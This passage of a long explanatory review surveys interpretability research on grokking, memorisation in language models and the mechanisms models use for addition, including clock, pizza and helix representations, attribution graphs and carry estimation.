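A gradual change inside the network can cause a sudden change in accuracy because a model outputs only its top-scoring answer. If the rule gives the right answer a score of 4 and leftover memorisation gives a wrong answer a score of 5, the model outputs the wrong answer. It switches to the right one when the rule's score rises to 5.1. These measurements required knowing the final rule, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

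### Why a rule can beat memory

Once a network has memorised its training set, there seems to be little reason for it to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, locate the reason in weight decay. The training procedure minimises

total loss = prediction error + (α / 2) × ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α sets how much size matters. Bigger parameters let a network give right answers higher scores, which lowers the first term and raises the second. A mechanism that gets high scores from small parameters is "efficient" in their sense, and training should strengthen it at the expense of less efficient ones.

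Memorising takes more resources with every example, while a general rule needs nothing extra for new examples it already covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising takes 1 unit per example and the rule takes 2,000 units in total. The critical dataset size is then 2,000 examples, above which the rule takes fewer units than memorising. The delay in grokking has a separate cause: the rule takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues saw no grokking in a simulation where memorisation and the rule developed at the same speed.

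To test whether memorising takes larger parameters than a general rule, researchers trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, but networks using the angle rule did not.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had learned, which nobody had reported. The researchers took a network that had learned the rule perfectly and continued training it on a small subset of the same correct examples. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, because memorising so few examples was more efficient than using the rule. As predicted, the critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The researchers also looked for networks that would end up with a mixture of rule and memory, and found at least 6 in 200 runs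 near the critical size. In one example, test accuracy levelled off at 83%.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, since Power and colleagues saw grokking in a million-step run without it. Varma and colleagues accept this and suspect that something else in ordinary training also favours efficient mechanisms, but more weakly. But in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or a similar pressure.

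Networks can learn a general rule without the long delay between memorising and generalising known as grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced this delay on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where others had found it. Some networks never progress from memorising to generalising. The transformer in *Too Big to Think* (2025) scored about 98% on additions and subtractions of the kind it had trained on, but stayed at 0% on held-out cases despite prolonged training.

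### More than one rule for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the angle rule, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed attention to weight both numbers equally. This made it hard to multiply one number's cosine by the other's, as the Clock requires, and the network learned a different rule, the Pizza.

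The Pizza also starts from points on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them. With modulus 12, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both make 3. Their midpoints lie in opposite directions from the centre, at 225 and 45 degrees, so they are on the same line through it. Every pair that sums to 3 has its midpoint on this line. Each answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint, unless the midpoint is the centre.

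The weakness is pairs of opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair should give 8 and the second 10. The Pizza's scores therefore include an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

Clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b) / 2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are not on another, so combining several imperfect copies of the rule makes up for the errors of each.

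Both networks learned the same task from the same training data, so a perfect test score would not be enough to tell which rule a network uses. It would not even be enough to tell whether the network uses only one, since Zhong and colleagues also found networks that run several rules in parallel. The frequencies a network ends up with seem to depend partly on luck. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket" mechanism to explain how they emerge, in which some randomly initialised parts of a network start with an advantage.

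In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. This is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. With modulus 12, for example, dividing 7 + 8 by 4 leaves 3, so the answer must be 3, 7 or 11. Dividing the same sum by 3 leaves 0, so the answer must also be 0, 3, 6 or 9, and only 3 is on both lists. The networks' groups are less sharply defined, but the number of frequencies they need grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

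If McCracken and colleagues are right, heuristics and general algorithms are less distinct than they seemed. Each frequency works like a heuristic because it narrows down the answer without determining it, but the combination is general because it covers every pair of numbers. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same algorithm then depends on the level of description, though the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers however it is described.

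### Memorised passages in language models

After training, a language model contains both memorised text and general mechanisms. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, gave GPT-Neo-125m, a small open model, the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 4,047 cases, or roughly one in 4,000. Some of their examples are formulaic sports biographies, so a model might produce part of an exact match by following the template, without having memorised the particular article.

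Lasy and colleagues looked for two circuits, one that starts a recitation and one that keeps it going. The starting circuit needed 141 connections, 0.43% of the model's total, and the continuing circuit needed only 14. Disrupting the starting circuit also stopped recitations already under way, and the share of cases in which the model chose the memorised token fell from 97% to 12%. The continuing circuit could not start a recitation. The researchers suggest that a small circuit controls when the model recites, while the text itself is spread through the model.

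Disrupting the starting circuit also worked on other kinds of text. On GitHub code, it cut the share from 77.6% to 9.3%. Causing recitation was harder, and on general web pages the continuing circuit raised the share only from 5.2% to 23.8%. The circuits also did badly when the researchers replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of matched examples. The researchers doubted that the 14-connection circuit was complete because it was so small.

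Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tried to separate memorisation from general ability by layer. In models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, they changed the attention heads in one layer so that each token could read only from its own position. Doing this in later layers prevented much verbatim recall and left scores on general tests largely intact, while doing it in early layers damaged both. They show mathematically that an early disturbance can grow as it passes through the rest of the model and may damage whatever comes later, so the result doesn't prove that general ability resides in the early layers. Exact recall is also a fragile measure because one wrong token counts as a failure, though they counted partial matches as well.

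*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) looks for the separation in the model's weights. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move a little in some direction:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised passage and zero on 9,999 other texts, so its average curvature is 0.01. Another direction, which helps a little with every text, has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average is 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should then remove memorised passages first.

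In one sample, the original model continued an advertisement with "With historical records, you do." After the curvature edit, it continued with "What if you could know when and", which is fluent but different. Another editing method left the model repeating the word "measure". The curvature edit largely preserved logical reasoning but worsened arithmetic and factual recall.

The model may have lost arithmetic because it had stored sums the way it stores passages. Or it may have had a real procedure for sums that looks like memory by this measure, because most text contains no sums and the procedure is rarely used. Low average curvature shows that a direction matters to few texts, which can be true of a specialised rule as well as a stored answer.

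### Which documents an answer depends on

Another approach is to trace a model's answers back to its training text. Researchers could in principle remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but for a large model this would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the effect instead:

influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is the change in parameters that would most quickly make the answer or the document more probable, and H is the matrix of curvatures. A document has a large influence if learning it would move the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more probable.

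*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) examines which pretraining documents most influenced models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones. For factual questions, these documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. The documents for mathematical questions usually didn't contain the answer, but they often demonstrated a method, for example as a formula or a piece of code. The same documents also tended to influence answers to many mathematical questions of the same type.

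This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models answer such questions by finding stored text. If a model looked up the slope of a line, a document containing that slope should influence its answer most. But influence functions are approximations, and they trace an ability to training data without identifying the mechanism the model learned. A model could learn one general procedure or a large set of partial rules from many worked examples.

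### Does a circuit "snap" into place?

The essay in Inference Magazine gives a popular account of how large models acquire circuits, which it presents as a hypothesis. It suggests that a model first memorises a lookup table, and that enough examples then lead it to favour a circuit, so that "it seems like a circuit 'snaps' into place". This partly matches the small networks trained on modular addition, which memorise first and learn the general rule only if they have enough data. But the rule took thousands of passes through the data to form in those networks, and only the test results changed suddenly.

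Large models also train under different conditions. The modular addition network trained on each pair about 10,000 times before it generalised, while a language model typically trains on most of its text once or a few times. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of the sharp jump requires two distinct groups of mechanisms, one memorising and one general, with nothing in between. They expect language modelling to involve many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and in how fast they develop.

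Direct evidence from pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, is still limited. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examines ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies) of the model OLMoE. It treats a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it is low and stable, then looks for later improvement on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. The checkpoints are about a tenth of the training run apart, so they can't show whether an improvement between two of them was sudden or gradual. The study also focuses on examples that the model eventually gets right consistently, which makes a clear transition easier to find.

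*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) raises two further objections to the OLMoE study. The OLMoE model was fine-tuned before it was tested, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone, and grokking was defined by training loss, with no held-out text for comparison. The 2026 paper instead tracks grammar across checkpoints and reports delayed generalisation, along with changes in the model's internal representations. "Analogue" is a fair description of this result, because a model can learn grammar late in training without first memorising sentences and then replacing them with a general rule.

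The best example of a sudden change in language models is still the copying circuit, which forms abruptly early in training, but Olsson and colleagues did not show that it replaced memorised answers. The partial rules that language models use for arithmetic develop gradually.

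## How language models add two numbers

Small networks trained only on modular addition can learn to represent numbers as angles on a clock face and add the angles. Language models learn arithmetic from general text, most of which contains no sums, yet the better ones get nearly all small sums right. Three groups of researchers have studied how language models do this. One found thousands of neurons that each apply a partial rule. Another found a version of the clock-face method. The third found two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Because the groups used different models and tools, it is unclear whether they found three mechanisms or described the same one in different ways.

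### Neurons that each cover part of the problem

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number was a single token, and used the ones it answered correctly to look for the arithmetic circuit. To find which parts of the model mattered, they replaced a part's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probability of the original answer, 158, fell and that of the other answer, 38, rose.

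In the smaller Llama model, the circuit works roughly like this:

1. The first MLP adds details to each number's vector. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8.
2. A few attention heads copy this information to the position of the equals sign. One head copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number.
3. MLPs in the second half of the model raise the score of the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only at this last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

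The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Nikankin and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing the right answer's score with the highest score of any token, so 0.96 is not the share of answers the circuit got right. If the right answer were 158, and the circuit gave 158 a score of 24 and 168 a score of 25, the ratio would be 0.96 before the usual correction for a baseline, but the circuit's answer would be wrong.

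The researchers then looked at single neurons. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to keep faithfulness high. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158, but also the scores of thirty other numbers. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers with a 5 in the tens place. If each neuron adds one point, 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two.

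Other neurons respond to remainders, for example when both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Some respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction these favour the answer 0. Neurons that depend on only one of the numbers often don't favour likely answers, and seem to prepare information for later layers.

Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. The standard was fairly loose. A neuron matched a rule covering k problems if the rule covered at least 60% of the k problems that activated the neuron most. That is hard to reach by chance for a narrow rule, but an unrelated neuron would already reach about 50% for a rule such as "the first number is even", which covers half of all problems.

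The ablations are better evidence that the rules matter. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was limited partly because each problem falls under several rules, and the neurons for the other rules still make the right answer more likely. The researchers then worked out which rules should apply to a given problem and switched off neurons for those rules together. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply, so the rule assigned to a neuron predicted which problems depended on it.

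The labels were less useful for explaining mistakes. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right for numbers up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. They expected to find too few applicable neurons for the failures, but found more than for the correct answers. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failures, but this is a small difference to base an explanation on.

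To see how the rules develop, the researchers examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of its training to the end, at step 143,000. The neurons of the final model took on their rules gradually. At each stage, the neurons that already had their rules accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule-like neurons contributed. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers found no sign that the model first memorised answers and then switched to rules, as happens in grokking. But they did not examine the period before step 23,000, when the model was poor at arithmetic, and it could have memorised some sums and lost them during that time. Pythia also never became good at these problems, getting only 30% of the additions right.

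### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how a model represents numbers. They ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and found patterns in the residual stream that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The numbers from 0 to 99 also lie roughly in order along a straight line. The researchers added a pattern with a period of 100, because it was strong in the data and because people count in tens. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix:

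helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The list has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle. C is a matrix that the researchers fit to the model's activity. To add two numbers, the model would add their positions on the line and their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, leaving out full turns, this gives:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Total | What it says about the answer |
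|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | close to 95 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

The model doesn't place numbers on the line precisely enough to add using the line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding along a line that fit GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly, and got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets over 80% right. The circles make up for the line's imprecision, because neighbouring numbers are far apart on the small circles.

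In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and patched in the original number's activity. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer, while patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. Patching in the nine directions along which the numbers vary most raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions did about as much harm as removing the number's whole vector.

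So the helix holds most of the information that GPT-J uses for addition, but not all of the model's information about numbers. On three of five other tasks, including division by 5, the nine general-purpose directions did better than the helix. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with sums of waves, performance was about 75% of what they got with the real inputs.

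The most important gap is the addition itself, the step that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step, though they suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities behind the clock-face method. Finding a helix for 95 doesn't show how the model added, because a model that represents all numbers as helices may well represent its answer that way whether a rotation, a table or a set of partial rules produced it. The evidence for the helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and the researchers think that model probably uses a modified method.

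The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Changing a number by 10 doesn't change its position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and moves it only 36 degrees around the circle with period 100. If answers were scored by adding the cosines of their angles from the correct sum on all four circles, the correct answer would score 4, an answer off by 10 would score 3.81, and an answer off by 1 would score only 1.12.

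Missed carries don't seem to explain the errors, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

### Two paths to 95

The third account comes from Anthropic's attribution graphs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, show the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. Two paths run through it:

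- On the rough path, features for numbers of about the right size activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- On the exact path, features for the last digits activate one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough path's estimate doesn't have to be exact, but an estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85, and the answer would have been off by 10. No step in this outline carries a 1, although the model's output described carrying one when asked.

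The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. Anthropic's researchers give a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. A feature in their method adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active if the total passes a threshold. If a feature was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the four contributions together would be more than twice the threshold. The same four contributions make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those pairs would also pass the threshold, even though their sums are 4 and 6. A feature that adds separate contributions from the two numbers therefore can't detect every sum of 5, and no others, in one step.

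The researchers tested the graph by reversing groups of features in the model. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the exact path and left the rough one mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. When they reversed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The paths seem separate, but the feature labels do not exactly predict the model's answers.

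This graph was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### Where the accounts agree

The period-10 circle and Claude's exact path both compute the last digit of the sum. In the table above, the angles for 6 and 9 add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn past 180 degrees, the position of 5.

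A neuron can also implement a rule about the answer by applying a threshold to a wave. For example, a neuron might take cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) as its input and be active only when that input is above 0.9. The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as implementing a rule about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave with a period of 10. With a longer period, the neuron would be active for a range of answers instead.

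*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this connection by identifying 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write to waves of different periods. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models also use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token.

The studies still disagree somewhat. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules and argue that the waves are only part of the mechanism. The other two studies have better evidence that the steps happen in order. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 affect the answer mostly through later components, and Claude's graph has a step between the inputs and the sum. Nikankin and colleagues seem to be right about the waves. Anthropic's researchers found important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and repeating waves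 don't describe these features well.

The three studies cover only a handful of models. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of other sizes may have learned other methods.

### Whether partial rules can make a general method

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" for arithmetic. Their case against memorisation is good. The numbers from 0 to 300 form 90,601 ordered pairs, and most of the important neurons respond to broad patterns among them. These neurons therefore store rules rather than a table of sums, although many sums this small may well have been in the training text.

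Their case against an algorithm is weaker. They cite the model's mistakes, but people who know column addition also make mistakes, and a noisy version of a correct procedure would too. They also note that each neuron's rule is partial, but so was each frequency in the modular addition networks, and together those frequencies covered every pair. Similarly, ten rules about last digits cover every sum, and a series of overlapping ranges covers every size within a limit.

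If a model's set of rules were incomplete, its mistakes should occur where few rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues found the opposite. Their result and GPT-J's tendency to miss by exactly 10 suggest that the models have a nearly complete set of rules but apply them imprecisely. For two-digit sums, the rules in the better models together come close to a general method, even though no single neuron contains it. Models do add with partial rules, but it doesn't follow that they will fail on two-digit sums they have not seen.

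The method is general only for small numbers. To choose the right number ending in 5, Claude's rough path has to be within 5 of the answer. For a sum of 95, that allows an error of about 5%, but for 4,747 + 3,838 = 8,585, the same two paths would allow an error of only 0.06%. Column addition does not need more precision as the numbers grow. A model could add rules for the middle digits, but each extra digit would require more rules.

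Accuracy falls as numbers grow. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests with numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right and Pythia got 77.2%. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests with numbers up to 300, GPT-J got 23% and Pythia 30%. The prompts also differed, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's instruction to output only a number improved both models' accuracy, so number size does not explain the whole drop. But GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it does not simply extend its two-digit method to three digits.

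### Carrying in longer sums

Models write long answers in several tokens, usually starting from the left. To write a digit, a model must therefore account for any carry from columns it has not yet written. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers.

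Wen and colleagues propose that the model adds up the current column and estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so with the carry the model should write 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

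If the estimate is slightly noisy, the model should make mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. As predicted, mistakes were frequent near 1 and 2 and rare near 1.5, and almost all were off by one. The best fit gave a typical noise of 0.05. With that much noise, a Φ of 1.51 would almost never cause a mistake, but a Φ of 0.98 would produce a false carry about a third of the time.

Probe results also suggested that the carry is the weak step. Wen and colleagues got 96.0% of digits right when they combined the column sum a probe read from the model with the true carry, and 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with the carry a probe read from the model.

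These findings don't yet establish a circuit, and the probes can't show that the model uses the carry. The researchers also shifted the model's activity from states where it writes 4 towards states where it writes 5, and the output changed as they predicted. But they did this at the last layer, where the shift should favour 5 however the model worked out the carry. The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence, because the proposed mechanism predicts where they should occur.

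Qwen adds the columns separately, which is closer to the method people learn at school than anything in the studies of small numbers, but it handles the carry differently. In 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,444, every column adds up to 9, so nothing carries and Φ for the first column is 0.999999999. If the last digit of the second number is 5 instead of 4, a 1 carries all the way to the front and Φ is exactly 1. A model with noise of about 0.05 could not tell these values apart, so if Wen and colleagues are right, it would have to guess the first digit of its answer. Someone adding the columns from the right would get both sums correct, and so could a model that first wrote out the columns in that order, because each carry would be in the text before it was needed.

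## Whether one addition circuit serves differently worded problems

Studies of how models add small numbers mostly used bare prompts such as "36 + 59 =", but sums in ordinary text rarely look like this. To fill in a table or work out a date, a model first has to identify the problem as addition, and the numbers may be written as words or not appear in the text at all. A model could learn a separate mechanism for each kind of problem, or it could convert them all into a form that one mechanism can add. Researchers have tested this by looking for the same components in differently worded problems, and by moving activity from one kind of problem into another to see whether it still works.

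### The "6 plus 9" feature in tables and citations

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one of its features stands for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Lindsey and colleagues looked at other text that activates this feature and found sums that nobody had written as sums:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, one measurement starts at minute 6. The previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.
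- In a business table, costs have been rising by about $9,000 a month. The last one is $26,880 and the next is $35,820.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next item is the year of publication, 1995.

Completing the citation requires addition because the journal publishes one volume a year, so the publication year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The founding year is not in the text, so the model has to supply it. The attribution graph for this citation contains features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. These combine with five features that the researchers recognised from their graphs of plain sums.

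The model might still have memorised this volume's year, so the researchers intervened on the addition feature. Suppressing it changed the model's prediction, mostly through its effect on later features for the sum. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The replacement alone would be weaker evidence, because strongly promoting numbers ending in 8 might override a memorised year. Together, the two results show that the model relied on the addition feature for this citation.

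The model can also use a sum without writing it down, as when it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the output 9, but they also feed a calculation that uses 9 as an intermediate step. Features for the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

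### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to solve problems about months. When the prompt asks for the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. Small networks use a clock-face method for modular addition, which seems ideal for months because they repeat every 12. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't add this way, even though it represents the months as points on a circle.

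The sum uses the same kind of features as plain addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where some of the researchers work, explains the example one circle at a time. The circle with period 10 puts 14 in the same place as 4, and features with longer periods help tell them apart. If the model used a circle with period 12, 14 would be in the same place as 2, and the model would never represent 14.

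The model's mistakes fit this account. On questions that asked for the month up to 24 months ahead, Llama got every answer right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% right when it was more. Turning a clock hand would not explain this gap, because moving the hand past 12 is no harder than moving it from 3 to 5.

To test causation, the researchers trained a program to find a few directions in the residual stream that transfer the answer when the activity along them is copied from one prompt to another. They did this separately for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The month task required 8 directions out of 4,096. They then copied activity between tasks, which the program had not been trained to do.

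The researchers first moved activity from sums into questions about months. Activity from "6 + 8 =" should make the model answer "February" whatever the question was. At layer 18 of 32, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. They then did the reverse, moving activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model wrote the expected number, 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. This change never made the model more likely to name a month.

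The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model wrote different numbers for them, which suggests that the moved activity carried more than the month. When the model had answered the original question wrongly, the intervention still revealed the right sum in 63% of cases. For example, the model could compute 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert it to June.

The researchers found further evidence in the 28 neurons that write to waves of different periods. They had selected these neurons, about 0.2% of layer 18's MLP, for writing strongly to the directions that carry the sum. Switching off the 28 reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. Two of the 28 track whether the sum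 is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as 13 or 15 when the sum was 14.

Probes trained only on plain sums also let the researchers change the model's answers about months. For "four months after March", they could shift the sum from 7 to 6, which should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average but failed on some prompts, and they had to boost the features to ten times their normal strength. Goodfire therefore calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". Later layers may get information about the sum from elsewhere.

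The results for weekdays were less consistent. In the patching tests, the model seemed to count Monday as 5, but using probes to change the sum worked best when Saturday was counted as 0. The researchers call this messy and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not study how it gets from 14 to February. It might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately which month goes with each number. Accuracy fell to 31% for sums between 24 and 36, so whatever method it uses becomes unreliable for larger sums.

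Despite these gaps, the month questions are better evidence of reuse than a second set of number problems would be. Two problems with the answer "14" might share neurons because those neurons help the model write "14". A month question has a different word as its answer, so a shared output cannot explain why the model computes 14 as an intermediate step.

### Sums written in words

A model often can't add "forty-four" and "twenty-two", even if it has an addition mechanism that it can use to calculate with months. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, and each prompt included one solved example in the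 same format.

To find the units that mattered in each format, the researchers compared each problem with a version in which plus and minus had changed places, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They used a gradient method to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference between the model's two answers. The top 1% of neurons for problems in digits made up the "digit circuit". They then measured how much it overlapped with the top 1% for each of the other formats, as

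overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each set are also in the other. For Spanish and Italian, the share is about one in seven or eight. These shares are small, but two randomly chosen sets of this size would share only about one neuron in a hundred.

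Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate on number words. With only 13 models, this could partly reflect general ability, since a better model might share more neurons across formats and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. Comparing problems within each model avoids this difficulty. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied significantly more on the digit circuit for problems they got right than for those they got wrong. The same was true of 11 models in Spanish and 9 in Italian.

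The researchers confirmed this by direct patching. They gave a model the version with the signs switched and replaced the digit circuit's activity with its activity on the original problem. The more this moved the model back towards its original answer, the more likely the original answer was to be correct. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much weaker for random neurons.

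A model was almost always wrong when it hardly used the digit circuit and right more often when it used the circuit heavily, though it could still fail. Those failures make sense if addition is only one step. A model may misread "quarantaquattro" before it adds, or work out the sum and then write the wrong word, much as Llama can compute 30 and fail to answer June. The measurements don't show which of these happened, and de Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they identify the neurons but not the algorithm those neurons carry out.

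Anyone who only wants to know when to distrust an answer would do better with a simpler measure, entropy. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is unsure. In Llama-3.1-8B, use of the digit circuit explained 11.0% of the variation in whether English answers were correct, compared with 11.9% for entropy. In Spanish the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%, and in Italian 6.0% and 11.1%. Circuit use still added some information that entropy lacked, and it did at least as well as probes trained to predict correctness.

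When the researchers chose problems so that Llama got 80% right in every format, a circuit found in any one format, not just digits, predicted success in all the others. This suggests that all the formats use some of the same machinery for arithmetic. A circuit found using only digit problems that the model got wrong did not reliably predict success on problems written in words.

### Copying activity from a successful run

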